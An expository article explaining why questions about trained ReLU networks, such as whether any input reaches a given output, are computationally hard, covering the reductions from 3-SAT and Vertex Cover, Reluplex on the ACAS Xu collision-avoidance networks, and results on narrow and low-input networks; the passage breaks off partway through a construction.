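# The computational complexity of analyzing trained neural networks

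## Running a trained network and asking questions about it

A trained neural network is a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Running the network on one input takes little computation, but people who rely on a network usually want to know more than a single output. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two examples: whether small changes to a picture of a traffic sign can alter how a car's vision system classifies it, and whether an applicant's gender can ever change the decision of a lender's network. These questions concern every input the network could receive. Researchers in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, have proved that many such questions are hard to answer from the weights by any method, provided that some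 widely held conjectures are true.

Anyone who has an agent's weights and wants to predict what it will do faces the same difficulty. Newcomb's problem, set out in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), is a famous thought experiment about such a predictor. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being has already made its prediction when the player chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the second contains. Yet players who take only the second box almost always leave with $1 million, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

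To explain how the being in Newcomb's problem predicts our choices, Nozick suggested picturing a graduate student from another planet who first measures the state of our brains. Gardner printed the suggestion, which Nozick made in a letter, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his *Scientific American* column of March 1974. Measuring an artificial agent is trivial because its weights are stored in a file. The remaining question is whether predicting its choice by studying the weights takes more computation than running the agent.

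### One forward pass

Most of the theorems concern ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the neuron outputs max(0, weighted sum + bias). The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer usually omits the max, and a threshold converts the final number to a yes or no when the task requires one.

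Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

On the input (1, 1) the first hidden neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so the network outputs 2 − 2 = 0. On (1, 0) the hidden neurons output 1 and 0, and the network outputs 1. If each input is 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal.

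Computing an output in this way is a forward pass. The example has six weights, four into the hidden neurons and two out of them, and a pass takes six multiplications and about as many additions, plus two comparisons with zero. The pattern holds for any fully connected network: one multiplication and one addition per weight, so about two arithmetic operations per weight. A fully connected network with a billion weights needs about two billion operations for a pass. (Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply the same weight at many places in the picture and so do more work per weight.)

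Running a network on a few inputs can mislead. Bollig describes two networks of the same shape, with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it outputs the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and its function is much less obvious. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to compute the maximum with small errors. But on (−5, −5) all three hidden neurons output 0, and the network outputs its final bias, 0.07, instead of a value near −5. The first three runs don't reveal this failure, but someone with the weights could find it by hand in a minute.

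### Five kinds of question

If a network's input consists of n features, each 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. With two features, four passes are enough to answer any question about the network's behaviour. With 100 features there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs, and a computer that made a billion passes a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Answering questions about networks with many features is therefore practical only if there is a shortcut. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how much of a shortcut they can hope for. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) found natural questions about ReLU networks at several levels of this classification.

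The easiest question to answer about a trained network is what it does on a given input, which takes one forward pass. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, checking whether a restaurant bill exceeds the money in one's pocket is in P.

Deciding whether some input makes the network do X looks harder, because there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. But a yes answer has a short proof, the input itself, which one forward pass can check. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short, quickly checked proofs. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the everyday example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and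 a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k features of a given input can change a network's decision. The general question of whether any allowed input leads to an output in a given set is also NP-complete.

Safety engineers tend to ask the opposite question: "Does every input avoid X?" A no answer has a short proof, since one bad input refutes the claim. Problems of this kind make up the class coNP. Suppose a travel agent claims that no round trip through twenty given cities is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. A single shorter trip proves the agent wrong, but if the agent is right, there may be no short proof. An algorithm that answers "does some input do X?" also answers "does every input avoid X?", because one answer is the negation of the other. However,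 someone who finds a failure can prove it to a sceptic by showing the input, while the only proof that no failure exists may be a very long calculation.

Counting the inputs that make a network do X is a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. For example, a traveller packing under a weight limit can easily find a selection of possessions that fits, since an empty suitcase is within the limit, but counting all the selections that fit is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in #P. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting the inputs that make a network do X is also #P-complete. Dividing that count by the total number of inputs gives the probability of the behaviour when every input is equally likely.

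The last kind of question is whether a small part suffices for every input. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a network to sort its submissions. An author asks why a paper was rejected, and the editor replies that it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it could have changed the decision. Finding the shortest explanation of this sort means finding a small set of features that keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. Checking a proposed set against every combination of those values is itself a problem in coNP. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every case, a quick check succeeds?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, and the editor's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. One can also ask whether a small set of neurons inside the network does the job of the whole on every input.

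Theorists strongly believe that these levels are distinct, with some problems in NP outside P and some in Σ₂ᵖ outside NP. They also believe that #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ, though the comparison takes some care because #P problems have numerical answers, while problems in the other classes have yes-or-no answers.

### How a reduction works

Hardness proofs almost always work by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B therefore also gives a fast method for A, since we can translate any instance of A and solve the result. So if A is known to be hard, B must be hard too. A reduction in the other direction, from B to a hard problem A, would show only that there is a slow way to solve B.

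Barceló and colleagues prove their result about changing at most k features by a reduction from a problem called Vertex Cover. An instance of Vertex Cover is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, and a number k. The question is whether some set of at most k nodes touches every edge. (A museum that wants a guard at one end or the other of every corridor, and can afford k guards, has this problem.) One way to do the translation is short enough to give in full:

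1. Give the network one input per node, with 1 meaning that the node is in the set and 0 that it is not.
2. For every edge between nodes u and v, add a hidden neuron max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ). It outputs 1 if neither end is in the set, and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the network answer yes when all of these neurons output 0, and no when any of them outputs 1.

If the graph has at least one edge, the network outputs no when every input is 0. Changing at most k of the inputs to 1 can change the output to yes if and only if some set of at most k nodes touches every edge. Finding out whether such a set exists is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-complete, so deciding whether changing at most k inputs can change a network's output is NP-hard. The network in this proof has only one hidden layer, with one neuron per edge, and all its weights are 0 or −1.

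### How to read a hardness theorem

The networks that such a translation produces look nothing like the ones engineers train. These theorems concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) and P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm is right on every instance. An algorithm could still be fast on most instances, or on all those that training produces. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work.

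This is not reason enough to dismiss the worst case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists often observe that worst-case complexity tends to be a more reliable guide to difficulty than average-case complexity unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. An average over networks requires a probability distribution over networks, and nobody has a precise description of the one that training produces. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that the difficulty does not depend on finely balanced weights and remains after a little noise is added to them, at least when the verifier wants an exact answer.

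The theorems also describe how the difficulty of analysis grows as networks get larger without limit. They don't determine how long it takes to analyse any particular network. A small network with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, so trying them all is easy even if the general problem is NP-complete.

They also rest on conjectures. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a blog post, reports three polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch, in which the share who thought P and NP unequal rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the experts in the 2019 poll, it was 99%. The polls were small, with about 100 to 150 people each, and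 they don't prove the conjecture, but a theorem that fails only if P = NP is about as secure as results in complexity theory get.

### When part of the problem is small

NP-completeness is a coarse classification because it measures difficulty only against the total size of the problem. Some NP-complete problems can be solved quickly when one number in the problem is small. For example, Vertex Cover can be solved in about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the graph, where k is the allowed size of the cover, so with k = 10 a graph of size 10,000 takes about ten million steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) steps times a fixed power of the problem's size. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but the exponent on the size cannot depend on k.

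Clique, another NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to one another. Trying every group of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes on the order of nᵏ steps, or about 10⁴⁰ when k = 10 and n = 10,000. Theorists believe that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as Clique under reductions that keep the new parameter small whenever the old one is small. For a neural network, the obvious parameters are the number of inputs and the number of layers.

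A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives sharper bounds. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time subexponential in n, which rules out, for instance, an algorithm that needs only 2 to the power √n steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to take a stated value. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Relying on the hypothesis therefore means assuming more, but it also shows roughly how large the exponent must be. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm for Clique can do much better than an exponent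 proportional to k, so searching through all groups of k nodes is close to the best possible.

### Running and inspecting

Here, running a network means making forward passes on chosen inputs and using only the outputs, which computer scientists also call black-box access. Inspecting a network, or white-box access, means computing something from the weights other than by forward passes alone. For example, making the three passes that suggested a maximum was running Bollig's second network, and working out from its weights that two equal negative inputs switch off every hidden neuron was inspecting it.

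Trying all 2ⁿ inputs counts as running a network, however long it takes. A method that makes ordinary forward passes but records the outputs of hidden neurons counts as inspecting, because it uses more than the network's outputs. Nozick's graduate student, who measures brains, is inspecting. A being that built a copy of the player, offered the copy the two boxes and watched what it did would be running the player, and it would need to know what the player was going to see. If it knew that exactly, and the player were a ReLU network that chose in a single pass, one pass would be enough to predict the choice. If it knew only the range of things the player might see, it would have to answer the harder questions about many inputs at once. The hardness theorems limit both running and inspecting, because the algorithm in them receives the weights and may use them in either way.

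## Deciding whether any input produces a given output

A predictor that knows only the range of situations an agent might face can start by asking whether the agent would take both boxes in any of them. Safety engineers ask questions of the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing another aircraft's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best action.

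The networks, which take up less than 3 MB, were a potential replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible encounters and simulations cannot cover them all. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs, for example that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

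### The question in exact terms

An instance of the reachability question has three parts:

- a ReLU network whose weights and biases are fractions of whole numbers, so that a file can hold them exactly
- input conditions, which are linear inequalities such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- output conditions, which are linear inequalities such as y ≥ 3/2

The question is whether some input meets the input conditions and makes the network produce an output that meets the output conditions. The size of the problem is the number of digits needed to write down the network, the input conditions and the output conditions.

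Linear inequalities can express many conditions on a network's output. For example, "the network advises clear of conflict" means that the score for that advisory is no higher than any of the other four, which takes four inequalities. To verify that the network never gives this advice with an aircraft ahead, an engineer uses these inequalities as the output conditions of the reachability problem and proves that no input with an aircraft ahead produces an output that satisfies them.

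If every feature is 0 or 1, we can in principle answer the question by trying every input. We can't try every real-valued input, but a finite procedure still exists because a ReLU network computes a function made of a finite number of linear pieces.

### Activation patterns

On a given input, each ReLU is either active, meaning its weighted sum is positive and it passes the sum on, or inactive, meaning it outputs 0. The list of active neurons is the input's activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which has flat sides.

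The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. If we write s for x₁ + x₂, the four conceivable patterns are:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 | s |
| active | active | s ≥ 1 | 2 − s |
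| inactive | active | none | |

(On the border between two regions both formulas give the same output, so it doesn't matter which region the border belongs to.)

Suppose we want to know whether any input with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 produces an output of at least 3/2. If both neurons are inactive, the output is 0, which is too small. If only h₁ is active, the output is s, so s must be at least 3/2, but this pattern requires s to be at most 1. If both are active, the output is 2 − s, so s must be at most 1/2, but this pattern requires s to be at least 1. Checking these three cases therefore shows that none of the infinitely many inputs in this range produces an output of at least 3/2.

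The same procedure works for any ReLU network. For each neuron that the pattern lists as active, the weighted sum must be at least 0 and the output must equal that sum. For each inactive neuron, the weighted sum must be at most 0 and the output must be 0. Together with the input and output conditions, these requirements form a list of linear equations and inequalities. Checking whether any numbers satisfy the list is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

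This puts the reachability question in NP. If some input produces the required output, its activation pattern is a short proof, with one bit per neuron. The proof can be checked by solving the linear program for that pattern. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gave this argument to replace an earlier one by Katz and colleagues, which had a gap.

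Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself as the proof of a yes answer, since a forward pass can check it. This works when every feature is 0 or 1. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction can have far more digits than the description of the network. Membership in NP requires a proof of polynomial length, and Katz and colleagues gave no reason to think that a short input exists whenever some input produces the output. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem by guessing which neurons are active and using the linear program to handle the real numbers.

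Their argument also shows that the original idea of using an input as the proof works. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, then by a standard theorem it has one with reasonably short numbers. So whenever some input meets the conditions, a short one does too.

The difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns, not from the infinite number of possible inputs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so if k is fixed, solving one linear program per pattern takes polynomial time. If there are no ReLUs, a single linear program is enough, as Bollig notes. Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns, though many of these may be impossible, like the one in the fourth row of the table, especially if the network has few inputs.

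### Turning a formula into a network

Unless P = NP, no method can solve this problem in polynomial time, even one that avoids going through the patterns. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A list of 3-SAT conditions is called a formula, and here its variables take the values 1 and 0 instead of true and false.

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Carol. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for those the host invites and 0 for the others. The host has three conditions:

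1. At least one of them comes, so x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1.
2. Ann and Carol quarrel unless Bob is there, so x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 0.
3. The table has room for only two guests, so x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0 or x₃ = 0.

Each condition offers three ways to meet it. For each of these, let l be x if the condition asks for x = 1, and 1 − x if it asks for x = 0. Then l is 1 when the variable has the value the condition asks for, and 0 when it doesn't. The neuron max(0, 1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃) outputs 1 if the guest list breaks the condition and 0 if the guest list meets it. For the host's conditions, the neurons simplify to:

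- c₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- c₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- c₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

So far, the construction works only if every input is 0 or 1. In that case, the sum c₁ + c₂ + c₃ counts the broken conditions, and it is 0 exactly when the guest list is acceptable. But the input conditions are linear inequalities, which can restrict an input to the range from 0 to 1 but can't exclude the numbers in between. If every input is ½, every l is also ½, so the three l values in each condition add up to 3/2 and every c is 0. This happens for every formula, including those that no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies.

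To rule out such inputs, the network adds a penalty for each variable: x − max(0, 2x − 1). Up to x = ½ the penalty equals x, and from there on it equals 1 − x, so it measures how far x is from the nearer of 0 and 1. It is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere between them. (The x on its own can come from another hidden neuron, max(0, x), which leaves x unchanged because x is never negative.) The output of the network is the sum of the three condition neurons and the three penalties. Here it is at three inputs:

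| Input | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0): Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1): Ann and Carol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ + ½ + ½ | 3/2 |

For any formula, no term in the sum is negative when the inputs are between 0 and 1, so the output is 0 only if every term is 0. The penalties are all 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the condition neurons are then all 0 only if the inputs meet every condition. So the network can output 0 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

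A formula with n variables and m conditions can be converted in polynomial time into a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m neurons. A polynomial-time algorithm for the reachability question would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Since the question is also in NP, it is NP-complete. This construction rearranges one by Sälzer and Lange, whose network outputs n/2 minus the output of this one. They ask whether their network's output can equal n/2.

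Asking whether the output can ever be below ½ is just as hard as asking whether it can be exactly 0. This matters because the difference between a score of 0 and 0.001 is unimportant in practice. The two questions are equally hard because the output never falls below 1 if no assignment satisfies the formula. Suppose we round each number in an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded input breaks some condition, and the neuron for that condition outputs 1. Moving back to the original input lowers that neuron's output by at most the total distance moved, and the penalties add up to exactly that distance, so the network's output is still at least 1.

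Suppose the formula has 100 variables and 400 conditions. Its network has 600 hidden neurons and about 60,000 weights, including the many that are 0. A forward pass takes about 120,000 operations, which a laptop performs in well under a millisecond. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Programs called SAT solvers can rule out huge blocks of assignments at once, and they solve most formulas of this size quickly. But every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, every possible algorithm does too.

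Anyone with this network's weights can see which condition each neuron represents and write out the whole formula. Researchers usually understand much less about a trained network. Even with this knowledge, deciding whether the network can ever output 0 is as hard as 3-SAT.

### How simple can a hard network be?

Katz and colleagues also used a reduction from 3-SAT, but it fails when every input is ½. They tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. At x = ½, for example, the sum is 0. Setting every input to ½ therefore meets all of the conditions in the original construction, whether or not the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with a penalty that is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues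 corrected it in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper published in 2021, but according to Sälzer and Lange, that version still had the gap in the argument for membership in NP.

The theorem was true all along, and Sälzer and Lange later showed that it holds for much simpler networks than the original proof used. One hidden layer and one output are enough, as in the network above. Another of their constructions shows that the problem can be hard even if no ReLU receives more than one input. The ReLUs in this network only force the inputs to be 0 or 1. For each condition of the formula, the network has a separate output that adds up l₁, l₂ and l₃, and the output conditions require each sum to be at least 1.

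Restricting the weights doesn't help much either. These proofs rely on particular values, such as −1, ½ and 1, which training may be unlikely to produce in the right combination. But Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whichever two numbers we choose. If the input and output conditions can be arbitrary linear inequalities, it remains hard even when every weight and bias is c or −c for a single number c.

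In all of these constructions, the inputs that matter are at opposite ends of a range. Engineers often care about a much smaller region, such as the pictures that differ only slightly from a given picture of a traffic sign. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that checking a small region is also hard. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below a given threshold throughout a given region. This holds for any threshold and for any region that contains a ball, however small the ball is.

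Their proof uses a problem called Positive Cut. Suppose a teacher must divide a class between two buses. Each pair of pupils has a score, which is positive if they quarrel and negative if they are friends. The question is whether some division separates pairs whose scores add up to more than 0. Froese and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, and they translate it into a network as follows:

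1. Give the network one input per pupil.
2. For each pair of pupils i and j, add the hidden neurons max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ). One of them is always 0, and their sum is the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ.
3. Multiply each pair's distance by the pair's score and add up the results to get the output.

If a good division exists, setting the inputs to 1 for the pupils on one bus and 0 for those on the other makes the output positive. For example, suppose Dan and Eve quarrel, with a score of 3, and each is friends with Finn, with a score of −2 for each friendship. Putting Dan on a bus by himself separates him from both Eve and Finn, for a total of 3 − 2 = 1, and the network's output on (1, 0, 0) is also 1.

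Conversely, a positive output always gives a good division, even if the inputs are not all 0 or 1. If the pupils stand along a line at the positions given by their inputs, a divider placed anywhere on the line splits the class in two. As the divider slides from one end to the other, it separates each pair for a length equal to the distance between them, so the output is the sum of the separated pairs' scores, added up over the whole length of the slide. If this total is positive, the sum must be positive at some position of the divider, and the division at that position solves the teacher's problem.

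This network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs arbitrarily close to zero. For instance, the output for Dan's class is 0.001 at the input (0.001, 0, 0). Adding suitable biases moves this construction from zero to any other point and shifts the threshold to any other value. The problem is therefore just as hard when restricted to a tiny neighbourhood of one input.

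Froese and colleagues write that the case of one hidden layer and one output had been open. However, Sälzer and Lange had already proved a version of it with inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must equal a particular number. The 2024 result is still a considerable advance because it shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on the shape or size of the input region.

### Proving that no such input exists

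To answer their questions about the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that puts off choosing whether each neuron is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairing the inconsistency. The program splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only when repeated repairs of the same neuron fail.

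The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. When the other aircraft is well above or below and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network in use should advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. The program found an input for which the network advises neither, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations. The program ran out of time on some questions.

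Anyone can check that the fault is real by feeding its five numbers to the network and looking at the scores. A claim that no fault exists is much harder to check. For example, Katz and colleagues tested whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks, using more than 1.5 million case splits, or about 37,000 per network. A sceptic would have to check every case or trust the program, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct answer.

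Each case is easy to check. If a linear program has no solution, some multiples of its inequalities always add up to an obvious contradiction. In the two-neuron network, the pattern with both neurons active required s ≥ 1 and 2 − s ≥ 3/2, and adding these gives 2 ≥ 5/2. But a complete proof may need a contradiction for an exponential number of cases. Sometimes a few cases are enough, as they were for that network, but no known type of proof is short for every network and every output that the network cannot produce.

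It is unlikely that every true claim that a network never produces a given output has a short, quickly checked proof. The reachability question is NP-complete, so its complement is coNP-complete, and Bollig extends this to a broader class of claims about all inputs. If all such true claims had short, quickly checked proofs, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists believe that they differ. This is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make both classes equal to P.

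## Restricted architectures and approximate bounds

The reachability question is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. However, a particular network may belong to a restricted class for which the question is easy, or an approximate answer may be good enough.

Papers on restricted networks count layers in different ways. Here, a network's depth is its number of hidden layers, and its width is the number of neurons in each.

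### Narrow networks

The network we built from a 3-SAT formula has at least two hidden neurons per variable, so it gets wider as the formula grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose width stays small while their depth can grow. These networks have one input, a real number from 0 to 1, and one output. The problem is to decide whether any input makes the output 0. Width and depth are measured as above, without counting the output layer.

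The problem is easy for networks of width 1. Each hidden layer turns a number z into max(0, az + b), which either never falls or never rises as z increases. A chain of such functions has the same property, so as the input goes from 0 to 1, the output takes every value between its values at the two ends, and no others. Two forward passes, at inputs 0 and 1, therefore solve the problem without inspecting the weights.

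At width 4 the question is NP-complete. The proof is again a reduction from 3-SAT, but now the values of all n variables have to fit into a single number x. If they are stored as the binary digits of x, the network has to compute those digits from x. The first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce the jump because its output is a continuous function of its input.

Bournez and colleagues instead write the input in base 4, where the places are worth 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and use only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. Numbers that start with a 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with a 3 lie between ¾ and 1. No valid number lies between ½ and ¾, so a continuous function can climb from 1 to 3 in the gap:

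lead(x) = 1 + 8 max(0, x − ½) − 8 max(0, x − ¾)

If the host from the previous section invites only Bob out of Ann, Bob and Carol, the answers are no, yes, no, encoded as the digits 3, 1, 3. The input is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and lead(55/64) is 3, the first digit. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting this digit leaves 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, so the next digits are 1 and 3.

The network also keeps a second number, the flag, which starts at 0. It processes each condition of the formula as follows:

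1. Divide the flag by 4 and add ¾, which marks the condition as broken.
2. Read the digits of the input one by one, and subtract ¾ from the flag the first time a digit meets the condition.
3. Move each digit to the end of the input after reading it, so that the input is back in its original order for the next condition.

The final flag is a base-4 number with a digit of 0 for each condition met and 3 for each condition broken. If the host invites Ann and Carol but not Bob, the two quarrel, and only the second condition fails. The flag is then 0 after the first condition, 3/4 after the second and 3/16 after the third. If the host invites only Bob, the flag ends at 0.

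This takes three neurons per layer, two for the numbers and one for intermediate results. But it proves hardness only if the input must be a valid code. An input such as 0.6 doesn't represent any guest list, but it might still make the flag end at 0 when the formula has no solution. To exclude such inputs, Bournez and colleagues apply a small function n times. It removes the first digit if that digit is 1 or 3, and otherwise outputs 1, which further applications leave unchanged. After n rounds, a valid code has become 0, and a number with a wrong digit among its first n has become 1. A fourth neuron carries this result to the end of the network, where the network adds it to the number of broken conditions.

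The function has jumps, which the network can only approximate with steep ramps. The ramps let through some inputs that lie very close to a code with too few digits, and extra layers fill in the missing digits to make these approximately valid codes. The final output is 0 for some input if the formula has a solution, and at least ½ for every input from 0 to 1 if it doesn't.

The ramps have to be very steep because later layers greatly magnify small errors. For n variables and m conditions, each ramp has a width of 4 to the power −(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). For three guests and three conditions this is 4⁻³⁸, or about 10⁻²³. Such a number takes only a few dozen digits to write down, so the reduction is still fast. However, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, and a computer that ran the network a billion times a second could try them all in about a second.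 The theorem therefore applies to networks that compute with exact fractions and has little bearing on a single-input network that runs on ordinary hardware.

The problem is still open at widths 2 and 3. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that it is NP-hard even at width 2. If the input must be a valid code, the problem is NP-complete at width 3 and open only at width 2.

### Networks with few inputs

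The narrow networks that are hard to analyse are very deep, and their number of layers grows in proportion to mn. A network with few inputs and few layers is easier to analyse, because most of its conceivable activation patterns never occur.

Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons. Each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Ten neurons can therefore produce at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of higher dimension, and the maximum number of regions grows roughly like nᵈ. An algorithm can answer the reachability question by listing the regions and solving one linear program in each.

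For a hidden layer of 100 neurons, a computer that solved a million linear programs a second would need the following times:

| Inputs | Maximum number of regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 milliseconds |
| 5 | 79 million | 79 seconds |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7 months |
| 20 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 22 million years |

Inside one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of x, so the second layer's neurons again switch along flat surfaces and cut the region into at most about nᵈ parts. Each further hidden layer can multiply the count in the same way, so a network with h hidden layers has at most about nʰᵈ regions. In their work on parameterized hardness, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists them all in about nʰᵈ time. They write the exponent as (ℓ − 1)d because they count the output as one of the ℓ layers.

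The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Counting regions in this way lowers the limit from 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns to about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, which is still far too many to list. But for one of the properties, the Reluplex program needed an average of about 37,000 case splits per network. A high limit on the number of regions therefore doesn't show that a network is hard to analyse, although a low enough limit can show that it is easy.

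A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would be much better than listing regions, because it would keep d out of the exponent on n. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists under standard conjectures, even for one hidden layer. They reduce from a version of Clique in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour.

Suppose a cook wants a menu of one starter, one main course and one dessert, in which every two dishes go together. The network has one input per course, and the construction goes like this:

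1. Give each dish a whole number so that no two pairs of dishes have the same sum. For example, soup and salad get 1 and 2, fish and stew get 4 and 8, and tart and ice cream get 13 and 21.
2. For each course, add a function that is 1 when that course's input equals the number of one of its dishes, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 from the number, and stays at 0 elsewhere.
3. For each two courses, add a function of the sum of their inputs. It is 1 when the sum belongs to a pair that goes together, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4, and stays at 0 elsewhere.
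4. Add up the six functions to get the output.

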